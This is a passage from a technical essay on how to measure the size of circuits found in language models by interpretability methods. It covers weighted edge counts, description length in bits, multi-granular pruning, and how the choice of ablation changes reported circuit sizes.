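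The third team's method, which scores entire paths from input to output, did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small (CMD 0.02) but poorly in Qwen-2.5 (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method seems to depend on the score. Edin and colleagues later altered the gradients in EAP to account for components that compensate when another is ablated. Their method had an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but about the same CMD. They suggest that it is better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which CPR rewards but CMD does not, because CMD uses absolute values. The ranking of methods therefore still depends on the score, even when circuit sizes are on a common scale.

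### What a learned feature would cost

MIB's circuit track compares methods on a graph of components, which Arora and colleagues describe as less granular than their own tests on neurons and learned features. The formula can count individual channels inside a component, but Arad and colleagues define this count only for the coordinates of a node's output. An SAE latent usually involves many of these coordinates, so if a circuit kept every channel the latent involves, the formula would count nearly the whole node.

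This method extends naturally to counting latents instead of channels. If a node's dictionary has 32,768 latents, each latent would count as 1/32,768 of the node's outgoing edges. For the head with 46 outgoing edges, that is 0.0014 edges per latent. If the dictionary were retrained with 65,536 latents and the same latent appeared in it, that latent would count as only 0.0007 edges. A team could therefore halve its reported circuit sizes by doubling the width of its dictionaries, without changing the model or making the circuits easier to understand.

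Error nodes would create the opposite problem. An error node is a full-width vector, so keeping it would presumably count as keeping all 46 edges, the same as keeping the entire dictionary. In a circuit with 20 latents and one error node, the error node, which nobody has explained, would account for almost all of the size. That may be a fair warning to readers, but they could learn very little about the latents from the number.

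Published accounts of the benchmark do not seem to address any of this. MIB accepts SAE latents in a separate track for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The score there is the proportion of interventions that change the model's answer as predicted, and the number of latents doesn't affect it. One possible fix for the circuit track is to divide by the number of latents that are typically active, which can stay fixed as the dictionary grows. With 64 active latents, each latent would count as 46/64 ≈ 0.7 edges, whatever the dictionary's size. But the number of active latents is also a training setting, so researchers could still change how many edges a latent counts as without changing the model.

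### Pruning blocks, heads and neurons together

Another way to handle different units is to let one search choose among all of them, with a penalty for each kind. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, do this for GPT-2 Small and several larger models. They train switches for attention blocks (all the heads of a layer together), MLP blocks, single heads, the channels inside heads, MLP neurons and the coordinates of MLP outputs. Each switch m mixes the unit's activation on the original prompt with its activation on an altered one:

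m × original activation + (1 − m) × altered activation

Training minimises

(1 − λ) × (faithfulness loss + task loss) + λ × sparsity penalty

where λ sets the overall pressure to prune. After training, each switch becomes fully on or fully off, and turning off a block or head also turns off everything inside it.

GPT-2 Small needs about 55,000 switches, and only 24 of them belong to blocks. If every switch carried the same penalty, the blocks would hardly affect the total. Haider and colleagues therefore normalise the penalty within each kind of unit to between 0 and 1 before combining the kinds. There are 12 MLP blocks and 36,864 MLP neurons, so if the kinds carry equal weight, keeping one more block's switch on adds as much to the penalty as keeping 3,072 neurons' switches on. By the same arithmetic, one head's switch adds as much as 256 neurons' switches.

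These rates are based on how many units of each kind the model has, not on evidence about how hard each kind is to explain. They share the weakness of the weighted edge count, since a kind with more units gets a lower rate per unit. However, their role is more limited than that of MIB's formula. They guide a search, and the team then reports the share pruned at every level separately, so readers can apply their own rates.

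Those separate figures show how much the choice of unit can affect a circuit's reported size. The table gives results for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Edge Pruning trains a mask for each edge, and DiscoGP prunes edges and individual weights together.

| Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 19.4% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
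| DiscoGP | 59.0% | 0% | 98.5% | 93.1% |
| Multi-granular node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |

Of the four methods, node pruning finds the smallest circuit when size is measured in heads and blocks, but the largest when it is measured in edges. Converting between these units requires assumptions that can favor one kind of method. An edge method gets credit for removing a node only if it cuts every useful connection to it, while the edge count for node pruning assumes that all surviving nodes are fully connected. A separate run that also pruned edges among the surviving nodes raised the share of edges removed from 93.4 to 97.1 percent, so part of node pruning's larger edge count came from that assumption.

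The circuits also differ in quality. EAP's circuit never preferred the right name, so its small number of edges is no advantage. DiscoGP's output distribution is much further from the full model's than Edge Pruning's or node pruning's, and it uses zero ablation, which Haider and colleagues say limits the comparison. Edge Pruning offers the fairest comparison with node pruning. Its circuit stays closer to the full model's output, with similar accuracy and slightly fewer edges, but it has more than twice as many heads and twice as many MLP blocks.

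*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports in its abstract that its method prunes 33.34 percent more MLPs and 59.8 percent more neurons than earlier methods in the least favourable setting. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and they come from different tasks. The neuron figure refers to the coordinates of MLP outputs. For MLP neurons in the narrow sense, the smallest advantage is 73.6 percentage points.

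The IOI circuit can be used to check how far the results in MIB depend on how it counts the edges of each node. The circuit keeps 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks. Haider and colleagues count only the edges among these nodes, which make up about 6 percent of the graph's edges. MIB's rule also counts each node's edges to pruned nodes, so under it the same circuit would have about 8,800 edges, or 27 percent of the graph, which is more than four times as many.

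A node method that found this circuit could not fit it within the edge budget at any size up to 20 percent. If its circuits recovered nothing up to that size and matched the model at 50 percent, its CPR would be 0.65. NAP-IG's score of 0.76 for IOI in GPT-2 Small is not far from that, so the number of edges that nodes use could account for much of its deficit there, though the two studies use different prompts. Edge use is a weaker explanation for plain NAP, which scores 0.28 on the same task and model, about the same as a random ranking. A circuit like Haider and colleagues' would have fitted easily within half the edges, so NAP must have ranked the nodes badly. And if edge use were decisive, NAP-IG should not have beaten EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, where nodes use just as much of the edge budget.

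## Measuring a circuit in bits

MIB's conversion weights a unit by its share of the model's edges, regardless of how much there is to explain about it. Another proposal is to measure every unit by the length of its description. One bit settles a choice between two options, so picking one item from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits, whether the items are heads, neurons or latents. A circuit's size would then be the number of bits in its shortest description. The idea comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, under which the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the corrections needed to recover the data from it.

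### Accuracy against length

The research agenda *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) treats interpretability as a trade-off between a description's accuracy and its length. Listing every weight of a network would be perfectly accurate, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. Sharkey wants mathematical descriptions that use few objects, and then short verbal descriptions of what those objects do. A size in bits measures only the mathematical description.

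Commenters on the post doubted that such descriptions would be short. One expected a full account of a 10-terabyte model to take about 10 terabytes. Another pointed out that a dictionary could grow until only one latent was active at a time, which would not be useful. Sharkey answered that the description should be of the network's behaviour on a dataset. A description that reuses the same circuits on new inputs grows more slowly than a dictionary with one latent per input, which grows as fast as the dataset. The second commenter still thought that the result depended largely on the choice of allowable parts, and Sharkey had no formal definition to offer.

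Braun and colleagues supply a formula. Their method splits a network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and trains the pieces so that each input needs only a few of them. It also favours pieces of low rank. A rank-1 matrix reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. For a single input,

length = sum over active pieces of (log₂ C + α × rank)

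where C is the number of pieces and α is the number of bits allowed per rank. With C = 1,024 and α = 8, two rank-1 pieces that are active together cost 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits. Merged into one rank-2 piece, they cost 10 + 16 = 26. But if an input needs only one of them, the merged piece still costs 26 bits, and the separate piece would have cost 18. Merging therefore pays if both are active on more than 44 percent of the inputs that use either. At α = 40, the threshold is 80 percent.

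This formula is attractive because the minimisation determines the unit, so nobody has to choose it beforehand. However, the choice of α still controls how finely the network is divided, and at α = 0 all the pieces merge back into the original network. Braun and colleagues tested the method only on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which describes a later method with a similar aim, acknowledges that the length of the weights in use is only a proxy for the length of the computation they perform. Finding a principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is remains an open problem.

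In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) also measure SAEs in bits. If L of an SAE's D latents are active and each activation takes B bits, describing one token's activations takes at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 65 of 25,000 latents active and 7 bits per activation, that is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision. However, the SAE loses 7 percent of the variance.

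At the other extreme, they imagine a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one latent is active for any text. They report a description length of 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, the sum of log₂ D (about 1,999) and 7 bits for the activation. The published figure appears to be the product of those two numbers. The corrected length is still above 1,405 bits, so the fewest possible active latents do not give the shortest description.

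Counts and bits can also rank less extreme dictionaries differently. Suppose two unrelated features are each active on 10 percent of tokens. An SAE could replace them with three latents, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The average number of active latents falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but if each latent is either on or off, the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If the two features nearly always occur together, the three latents give a shorter description. The split lowers the average number of active latents in both cases.

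### Naming k nodes out of N

For a circuit, the simplest description is a list of its nodes. A model with N nodes has

N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

possible circuits of k nodes, a number usually written (N choose k). If sender and receiver number all of these circuits in an agreed order, one number identifies the right one, and it takes log₂ (N choose k) bits. There are six ways to choose two nodes out of four, for example, so naming a pair takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Stating k as well adds fewer than 20 bits for any of the graphs below.

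The table applies the formula to the average circuit sizes that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports for Gemma-2-2B. The latents come from 26 SAEs, one per layer, each with 16,384 latents.

| Unit | Nodes in the model | Nodes in the circuit | Bits to name the circuit | Bits per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 23 | 105 | 4.6 |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 18,323 | 8.2 |
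| SAE latents | 425,984 | 226 | 2,780 | 12.3 |

The neuron circuit has about ten times as many nodes as the latent circuit but takes only 6.6 times as many bits, because each latent is picked from a longer list. Measuring in bits also removes a loophole in the weighted edge count, under which a wider dictionary would make every latent count for less. With SAEs four times as wide, naming 226 latents would take about 3,232 bits, or two more bits for each latent. A wider dictionary reduces the number of bits only if the circuit then needs fewer latents.

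These figures illustrate the arithmetic and cannot be used to rank the units. Bit counts are comparable only between descriptions of equal accuracy, and Li and Subramani did not match their circuits for faithfulness. The neuron circuits also leave out the attention heads.

The number of bits needed to name a circuit has a more basic flaw as a measure of size. It rises until the circuit contains half the nodes, then falls to zero for the full model, because there is only one way to choose 234 components out of 234. It also depends on the code. The formula treats all sets of 23 components as equally likely, but about 22 of the 23 are MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Naming 22 of 26 MLP blocks and one of 208 heads takes about 22 bits, a fifth of the figure in the table. Another code might need even fewer bits, so any published length would be an upper bound.

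### Paying for the contents

Naming a single MLP block takes about 8 bits. In Gemma-2-2B, the block contains three 2,304-by-9,216 matrices, or about 64 million weights, and a reader who knows only its name does not know what those weights do. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* similarly criticizes the original IOI circuit, which has over two dozen heads of 64 channels each and leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, while circuits in sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons.

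Adding the contents to the bill requires a decision about what the reader already has. A neuron in this model has 3 × 2,304 = 6,912 weights. A latent has 4,608, half for the direction it reads and half for the direction it writes. At 8 bits per weight, the totals are roughly these:

| What the reader already has | Components | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and the dictionaries | 105 | 18,300 | 2,780 |
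| The model only | 105 | 18,300 | 8.3 million |
| Neither | 11 billion | 124 million | 8.3 million |

The order of the circuits by length differs in each row. With everything shared, the latent circuit is shorter than the neuron circuit. If the reader has only the model, the neuron circuit is far shorter, because the reader already has its weights but not the latents' directions. With nothing shared, the component circuit goes from shortest to longest. Even the 8.3 million bits for the latents are too few, because they leave out the model weights that compute one layer's latents from the previous layer's. These SAEs describe the residual stream between layers, so their directions show only what the circuit represents at each layer.

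The dictionaries can arguably be treated as shared. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a decoder takes a fixed number of bits to describe, while the bits needed to describe activations grow with the dataset, so the decoder hardly matters once the dataset is large. For circuits, the corresponding argument is that one set of dictionaries serves many tasks. The 26 dictionaries have about 1.96 billion weights, or 15.7 billion bits at the same precision. Naming latents instead of neurons saves about 15,500 bits per circuit, so the dictionaries would have to serve about a million circuits of this size to offset the bits needed to describe them. Those bits are easier to justify if people find latents easier to understand, which the number of bits needed to name them does not measure.

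Activations take additional bits to describe on every input. An MLP block's output has 2,304 coordinates, which take about 18,400 bits per token at 8 bits each, as many as it takes to name all 2,242 neurons. A neuron or latent needs only one number per token. Gao and colleagues' experiment with two-valued nodes is relevant here, because a node that works with only two values needs one bit where a more exact one might need eight.

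The description must also include the SAEs' errors. Li and Subramani hold each layer's error fixed at its value on the original prompt, and at one layer the error is 53 percent of the variance. Sending the error at 8 bits per coordinate would take another 18,400 bits per token for each layer. A coarser copy would take fewer bits but lose some accuracy.

The same formula applies to edges. GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges. Naming Elimadi's 1,000-edge IOI circuit takes about 6,400 bits and naming the 16,000-edge one takes about 32,500, so a 16-fold difference in edges becomes a fivefold difference in bits. If every edge also needs an 8-bit strength, the difference in bits is elevenfold. Whether the description should include the strengths again depends on whether the reader has the model.

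### Proposals that combine the costs

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete definition. Its "compositional description length" is the total number of bits needed to describe the wiring diagram, the contents of each part, and the interpretation of those contents in human terms. The aim is to find the shortest description that stays faithful to the network within a chosen error. Dividing a block into neurons makes each part simpler but the wiring longer, so it is worthwhile only if the total description gets shorter.

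This measure accounts for the choice of unit, so a component circuit can no longer look small because its weights are left out. The interpretation cost is the weak point. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the reader, and they concentrate on reducing the other two costs. Their argument that shorter descriptions will also be easier to understand holds only if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret. Choosing such a code requires evidence about human understanding, which the formula cannot provide.

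No published study appears to have reported the sizes of component, neuron and latent circuits for the same behaviour in bits. Definitions exist, but applying them requires first choosing the code, the precision and the shared knowledge. The table above suggests that the choice of shared knowledge could determine how the three kinds of circuit rank by size.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, take a more modest step by charging for edges and nodes together. They search for IOI circuits among the components of GPT-2 Small with the penalty

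λ × (edges kept) + γλ × sum over nodes of (d/2) × tanh(2e/d)

where d is the number of edges a node has in the full graph and e is the number the circuit keeps. The constant λ sets how much an edge must reduce the loss to be worth keeping. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line at first and then levels off, so a node's first few edges carry a surcharge that later ones mostly escape.

Suppose each node has 400 edges and γ is 0.5, the value Li and Janson generally use. A circuit that keeps 10 edges at each of 20 nodes incurs an extra penalty equivalent to about 100 edges for those nodes. If it keeps 200 edges at a single node, the extra penalty is equivalent to about 76 edges. The search therefore favors circuits with edges concentrated on fewer nodes. Li and Janson say that the extra penalty increases an edge's total penalty by at most 50 percent, but the increase can approach 100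 percent under their formula because every edge has a node at both ends.

Li and Janson admit that earlier work gives little guidance on whether a small, densely connected circuit is easier to understand than a larger one with fewer connections per node. The larger one may well be easier, since each node has fewer relationships to examine. They favour fewer nodes because they expect researchers to combine many circuits into an account of the whole model, and circuits with fewer nodes should interact in simpler ways. That is a reasonable motive for penalising nodes, but it does not determine how large γ should be. The penalty also only guides the search, and they report the size of a circuit they found for IOI as 385 edges.

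## Why a circuit may have no size apart from the test that selects it

Counting a circuit's parts, computing its share of a graph and adding up its bits all assume that there is a circuit to measure. The sceptical view is that a model and a set of prompts don't determine a circuit or its size until someone chooses a test.

Call the test T. It includes the kind of ablation, the performance measure and the target loss. The size of the smallest passing circuit is then

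k(T) = the fewest nodes or edges in any circuit whose loss under T is at or below the target

For a fixed T, k(T) is a definite number, even if no algorithm can find it. It can be definite even when the circuit is not unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated candidate explanations exhaustively in a small, controlled setting and found that incompatible explanations can pass the field's current criteria. That is evidence against a single true circuit, but different circuits can have the same number of edges. The sceptic therefore has to show that k(T) varies a lot between reasonable tests, and that none of those tests is the right one.

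### Six choices in one test

Much of the argument dates from 2024, when Miller and colleagues set out six choices that go into any ablation test.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, learned features |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| What to put in its place | Zero, a mean, the activation from another input, noise |
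| Where to ablate | Every token position, or only some |
| Direction | Start from the original prompt and destroy the signal, or start from an altered prompt and restore it |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Tests that sound equivalent can differ in which edges can carry information. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit. Researchers can instead run an altered prompt and restore the original activations inside the circuit. Information from the original prompt can then also travel along edges outside the circuit and contribute to the result, which the usual test prevents.

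Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit separately at each token position, and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. But they had described the circuit as a set of edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the scores rose substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

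The same circuit scored below 0 percent under some combinations, meaning it favored the wrong name, and above 100 percent under others, meaning it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. The median was well over 100 percent for edges at specific positions, the combination closest to the discoverers' hypothesis.

Less visible details also affected the score. The circuit did better on prompts that mention the repeated name first than on those that mention it second, and its score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means. The order of the arithmetic mattered too. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the average differences gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100 percent. Averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. The circuit's discoverers used the first method, and the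 second gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

These scores are for a fixed circuit, but they affect size if researchers use them to decide when to stop adding or removing edges. A researcher who wants a score of 90 percent would have to add edges to a circuit that scores 87, and could remove some from one that scores 110. Miller and colleagues did not measure how many edges each test would require on IOI, but they say a different test might have led the discoverers to a different circuit, and so to a different account of the algorithm.

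The same instability appeared in two other published circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer attention-only model. Its edge-level scores were much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about 33 percent. Resample ablation reduces it to 0 because it takes activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers who studied sports recall wanted to locate where it happens and did not claim to have the full circuit.

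### One compiled model, two correct circuits

With a trained model, a defender of circuit sizes can always reply that one of the tests is bad and that a true circuit still exists. Miller and colleagues therefore used models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know exactly what every part does.

One compiled model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. An MLP block in the first layer and an attention head in the second perform all the computation. The head also has a direct edge from the input, but the program uses from that edge only the encoding of each token's position.

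The positional encoding at position 3 is the same in every prompt. Under resample ablation, the replacement activation comes from a different string of characters but carries the same encoding, so cutting the edge that carries it changes nothing and the smallest circuit leaves the edge out. Zero ablation removes the encoding, so the smallest circuit has to include the edge. The correct circuit therefore differs in size between the two ablations, even though the model, prompts and algorithm are the same and fully known.

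Conmy and colleagues compared three discovery algorithms, treating the zero-ablation circuits of X-Proportion and a second compiled model as correct. The algorithms all used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered those circuits. When Miller and colleagues used the resample-ablation circuits as the standard instead and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. The earlier errors came largely from scoring the algorithms against circuits defined by a different kind of ablation.

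I think this is the cleanest argument for the sceptical view, although the difference in size is tiny. It proves that k(T) can depend on T even when we know the model perfectly, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a trained model.

### Ten nodes or a hundred

In trained models, the choice of ablation can change a circuit's size by much more than one edge. Jacob Drori's post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on a corpus of simple stories. In the sparse models, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. Drori closely followed the original pruning method and measured circuit size by the number of nodes.

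The simplest task is to match a pronoun to a name. After "when leo ran to the beach", the model should continue with "he". A second task is a simplified version of IOI, and a third is to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

Gao and colleagues had used mean ablation. Drori also tried zero ablation and found that it gave much smaller circuits at the same loss in all but one comparison. For the pronoun task, about 10 nodes were enough under zero ablation, while mean ablation gave circuits of about 100 nodes. The tenfold ratio is only rough, because both figures are approximate and the post does not give the loss for the larger one.

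The direction of the effect is surprising. In X-Proportion, the circuit had to be larger under zero ablation because zero ablation destroyed information that the other method preserved, and by that reasoning a pronoun circuit should also need more nodes under zero ablation. One commenter on Drori's post was also surprised, because they had generally found the opposite in earlier experiments.

These results are consistent because either mean ablation or zero ablation can give the smaller circuit. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the inputs, which can help the circuit or interfere with it. Zero ablation removes both effects. Which effect is larger depends on the model and the task, so researchers cannot correct for the choice of ablation with a fixed conversion factor.

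### How layer normalisation shrinks a circuit

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply before each block and before the final output, may partly explain very small circuits. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its magnitude, so weak and strong streams reach the next part at about the same strength.

Drori noticed that pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, and that the final normalisation step then amplifies what remains. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole stream has a magnitude of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 5 / 10 = 0.5. If a pruned circuit keeps five of those nodes and the stream's magnitude falls to 1, the signal is still 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. The five nodes appear to produce the same signal as all 50, though they supplied only a tenth of it in the full model.

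To prevent this, Drori ran the original model on each batch of prompts, saved the scale that each normalisation step divided by, and used the same scales in the pruned model. In the example, the five nodes would then produce a signal of only 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Freezing the scales led to much larger circuits at a given loss. Zero ablation probably benefits more from unfrozen scales than mean ablation does, because under mean ablation a removed node still outputs its mean, which adds to the magnitude of the stream.

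Most descriptions of a circuit would not mention whether the normalisation scales were frozen, and that choice is hard to see as part of the task. Drori considers freezing the right choice in principle, but it did not reliably produce better circuits. On the simplified IOI task, circuits pruned with frozen scales generalised better in a larger model and worse in a smaller one. Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each case, so unlucky settings could account for some of the difference.

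### What the smallest circuits got wrong

A small circuit would still be useful if it described the model correctly. Drori tested this in several ways on circuits pruned with zero ablation, and the results were mostly discouraging.

In the first check, the pruned model had to learn a nonsense version of the pronoun task, with "is" as the right continuation after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect the original model to do this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 percent for the target word. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so size did distinguish the real task from the nonsense one here. But 30 nodes is small by the field's standards, and a reader who saw only the node count and the loss would have no reason to doubt the circuit.

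Pruning can do this because choosing nodes stores information. Choosing 30 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 290 bits by the formula for naming a circuit, while the nonsense task is a single two-way choice. Drori points to earlier work in which similar masks performed well on vision tasks even in networks with random weights.

Circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the original model. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attends evenly to all the tokens because pruning removed every query and key node. In the original model, the same head attends strongly to the name. The pruned version works only because the remaining value nodes respond to names and hardly to anything else. It is smaller because it leaves out the step in which the model finds the name.

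Some nodes changed roles after pruning. One node in an IOI circuit is positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the pruned one. A node in the punctuation circuit separates questions from statements only after pruning. A labelled diagram of these circuits would accurately describe the pruned model but not the original model it is supposed to explain.

The last check used prompts outside the pruning data. In the simplified IOI task, a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should be followed by "him", referring to Leo. Drori pruned only on prompts with one male and one female name. Two rules fit those prompts equally well. One predicts the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name, and the other predicts the pronoun opposite to the gender of the second. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. On same-gender prompts,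 the original model gives the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent, so it must mostly follow the first rule.

Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so they implemented the second rule. Although all 77 passed the same test, comparing the sizes of two of them could mean comparing two different algorithms, one of which the model does not use.

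As Drori says, these results count against the pruning procedure more than against sparse training. They also count against zero ablation more than against the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used, because Drori switched to zero ablation early on and ran the later checks with it. Drori suspects that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though matching a pronoun would then have taken about 100 nodes. Drori had switched because zero ablation gave smaller circuits at the same loss. That usually indicates a better method, but here it may have indicated a more permissive test.

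### How much of the variation comes from the ablation

A tenfold difference on one task could be unusual. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines IOI in GPT-2 Small more systematically, combining seven choices in every permitted way: the discovery objective, the ablation, the altered prompts that supply replacement activations, the performance measure, the threshold, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

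Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 returned a circuit for the same behaviour in the same model. These circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A third had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000.

Mahale then divided the variance in the logarithm of circuit size among the choices. The pairing of an ablation with a set of altered prompts accounted for 78.8 percent, the ablation alone for 4.4 percent, the threshold for 4.1 percent and the performance measure for 0.7 percent. This is the strongest quantitative support for the sceptical view, but the percentages apply only to this set of options. More than half of the combinations returned no circuit, and 52 percent of those that did used the same performance measure. Mahale also tested only one model on one task, so could not compare the effect of the ablation with real differences between tasks.

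A circuit that works under one ablation can fail under another. Makou and colleagues used resample ablation to find circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, then tested the same circuits with mean and zero ablation. In the largest model, they started with the edges shared by all input conditions and added those specific to one condition. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points under resample ablation, 14 under mean ablation and less than 1 under zero ablation.

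The last figure mostly reflects a floor effect. Under zero ablation, accuracy was close to chance in the models with more than 410 million parameters, so adding a few edges could not restore it. The circuit's edge count describes a set of edges that does the task only while the rest of the model supplies activations from similar prompts.

### Agreeing on one test

The most practical reply is to have everyone use the same test, as MIB does when it fixes the counterfactual prompts for all methods. Judging by Mahale's figures, fixing both the ablation and these prompts would remove the largest source of variation in circuit size. Under a shared test, it is a fact that one task needs fewer edges than another.

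Circuits selected by the same test can still differ in other respects. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. Fixing the ablation method lowered this only to 70.1 percent, and fixing the performance measure, the most effective single step, lowered it to 59.4 percent. Among circuits of equal size, the figure was still 27.5 percent. Two teams could therefore report the same number of edges but attribute the behaviour to different parts of the model.

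It also matters whether a ranking under the agreed test would hold under another one. If it would, the choice of test changes the reported sizes but not which model has the smaller circuit. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones using mean ablation. Drori found the same on the pronoun and IOI tasks using zero ablation, with different models and a different kind of text. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. The ranking therefore mostly held under a change that altered the counts by a large factor. Drori leaves open whether it would also hold under a pruning method that prevents the failures described above.

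A second reply is to accept the sceptic's point and treat the ablation as part of the task's definition, as Miller and colleagues recommend. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name can use zero ablation. One who takes that for granted and wants only the components that determine which name it predicts can use mean ablation. The two circuits then perform different tasks, so there is no reason for their sizes to match.

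*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the resulting circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. All the circuits were given the same test, which used replacement activations from a matched prompt. The paper states that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit works when everything else is set to zero.

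Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 0, as did a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 92 percent. Senthil Kumar found that similarly sparse circuits from unmodified models were similarly fragile, and that those that withstood other ablations generally kept most of the graph. Requiring a circuit to pass several tests would make its size less arbitrary but might also make the circuit too large to be useful.

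Making the ablation part of the task is honest, but it means that sizes can't be compared across tests. It also doesn't fully explain why the sizes differ. If zero ablation simply set a more demanding task, it should have produced the larger pronoun circuits, but it produced much smaller ones. Some of the difference must come from side effects, such as the change in normalisation, that nobody would want to include in the definition of a task.

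### Is there a right ablation?

Li and Janson reject the sceptic's other premise, that no ablation is better founded than the rest. They ask how well the model could have done without a given component. To answer this, they need to replace the component with a value that carries no information about the current input. Many values satisfy that condition, but most of them do extra damage.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" distinguishes two kinds of harm from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, as when an activation from another prompt makes the model behave as if it had been given that prompt. Only deletion measures the component's importance. To minimize spoofing, the paper's method, optimal ablation, replaces each ablated activation with the constant that gives the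 lowest loss on the task, found by gradient descent.

The choice of ablation method makes a large difference to the measured loss. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the loss from optimal ablation was 11 percent of that from zero ablation and 33 percent of that from mean ablation. With circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 62 percent lower than mean ablation and 32 percent lower than ablation with matched prompts that contain other names.

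Part of this follows from the definition. Zeros and means are constants too, so the best constants do at least as well for any given circuit. Every circuit that passes a test with zeros or means therefore also passes it with optimal constants, and k(T) can only stay the same or fall. Optimal ablation gives a lower limit on the size of a circuit under any ablation whose replacement values are independent of the input. This limit is more principled than the size under an arbitrary choice of constant.

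It is less clear whether this size is the right one. Like means over task data, the best constants for IOI can still pass on to later layers the information that a name comes next. The constants are also trained together with the circuit, which gives the search more freedom to make a small circuit work. Drori chose zeros because they gave lower loss at a given size, and the resulting circuits turned out to be misleading.

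Li and Janson offer one piece of evidence for optimal ablation that does not rest on low loss alone. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit they found had a loss only 29 percent lower than the hand-built circuit of the same size. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one had losses 84 to 85 percent lower. If the hand-built circuit contains the parts that matter, its loss should be close to that of the best circuit found, and it comes closest under optimal ablation. But this assumes the hand-built circuit is right, and its score was among the first things Miller and colleagues questioned.

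### Removing parts in every combination

The most promising reply is to change which nodes the test ablates. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit at once. A commenter on Drori's post, who works on parameter decomposition, argues that this is too easy to exploit in a large graph, because a search can remove sets of nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter proposes ablating only some of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or by an adversary that looks for the most damaging subset.

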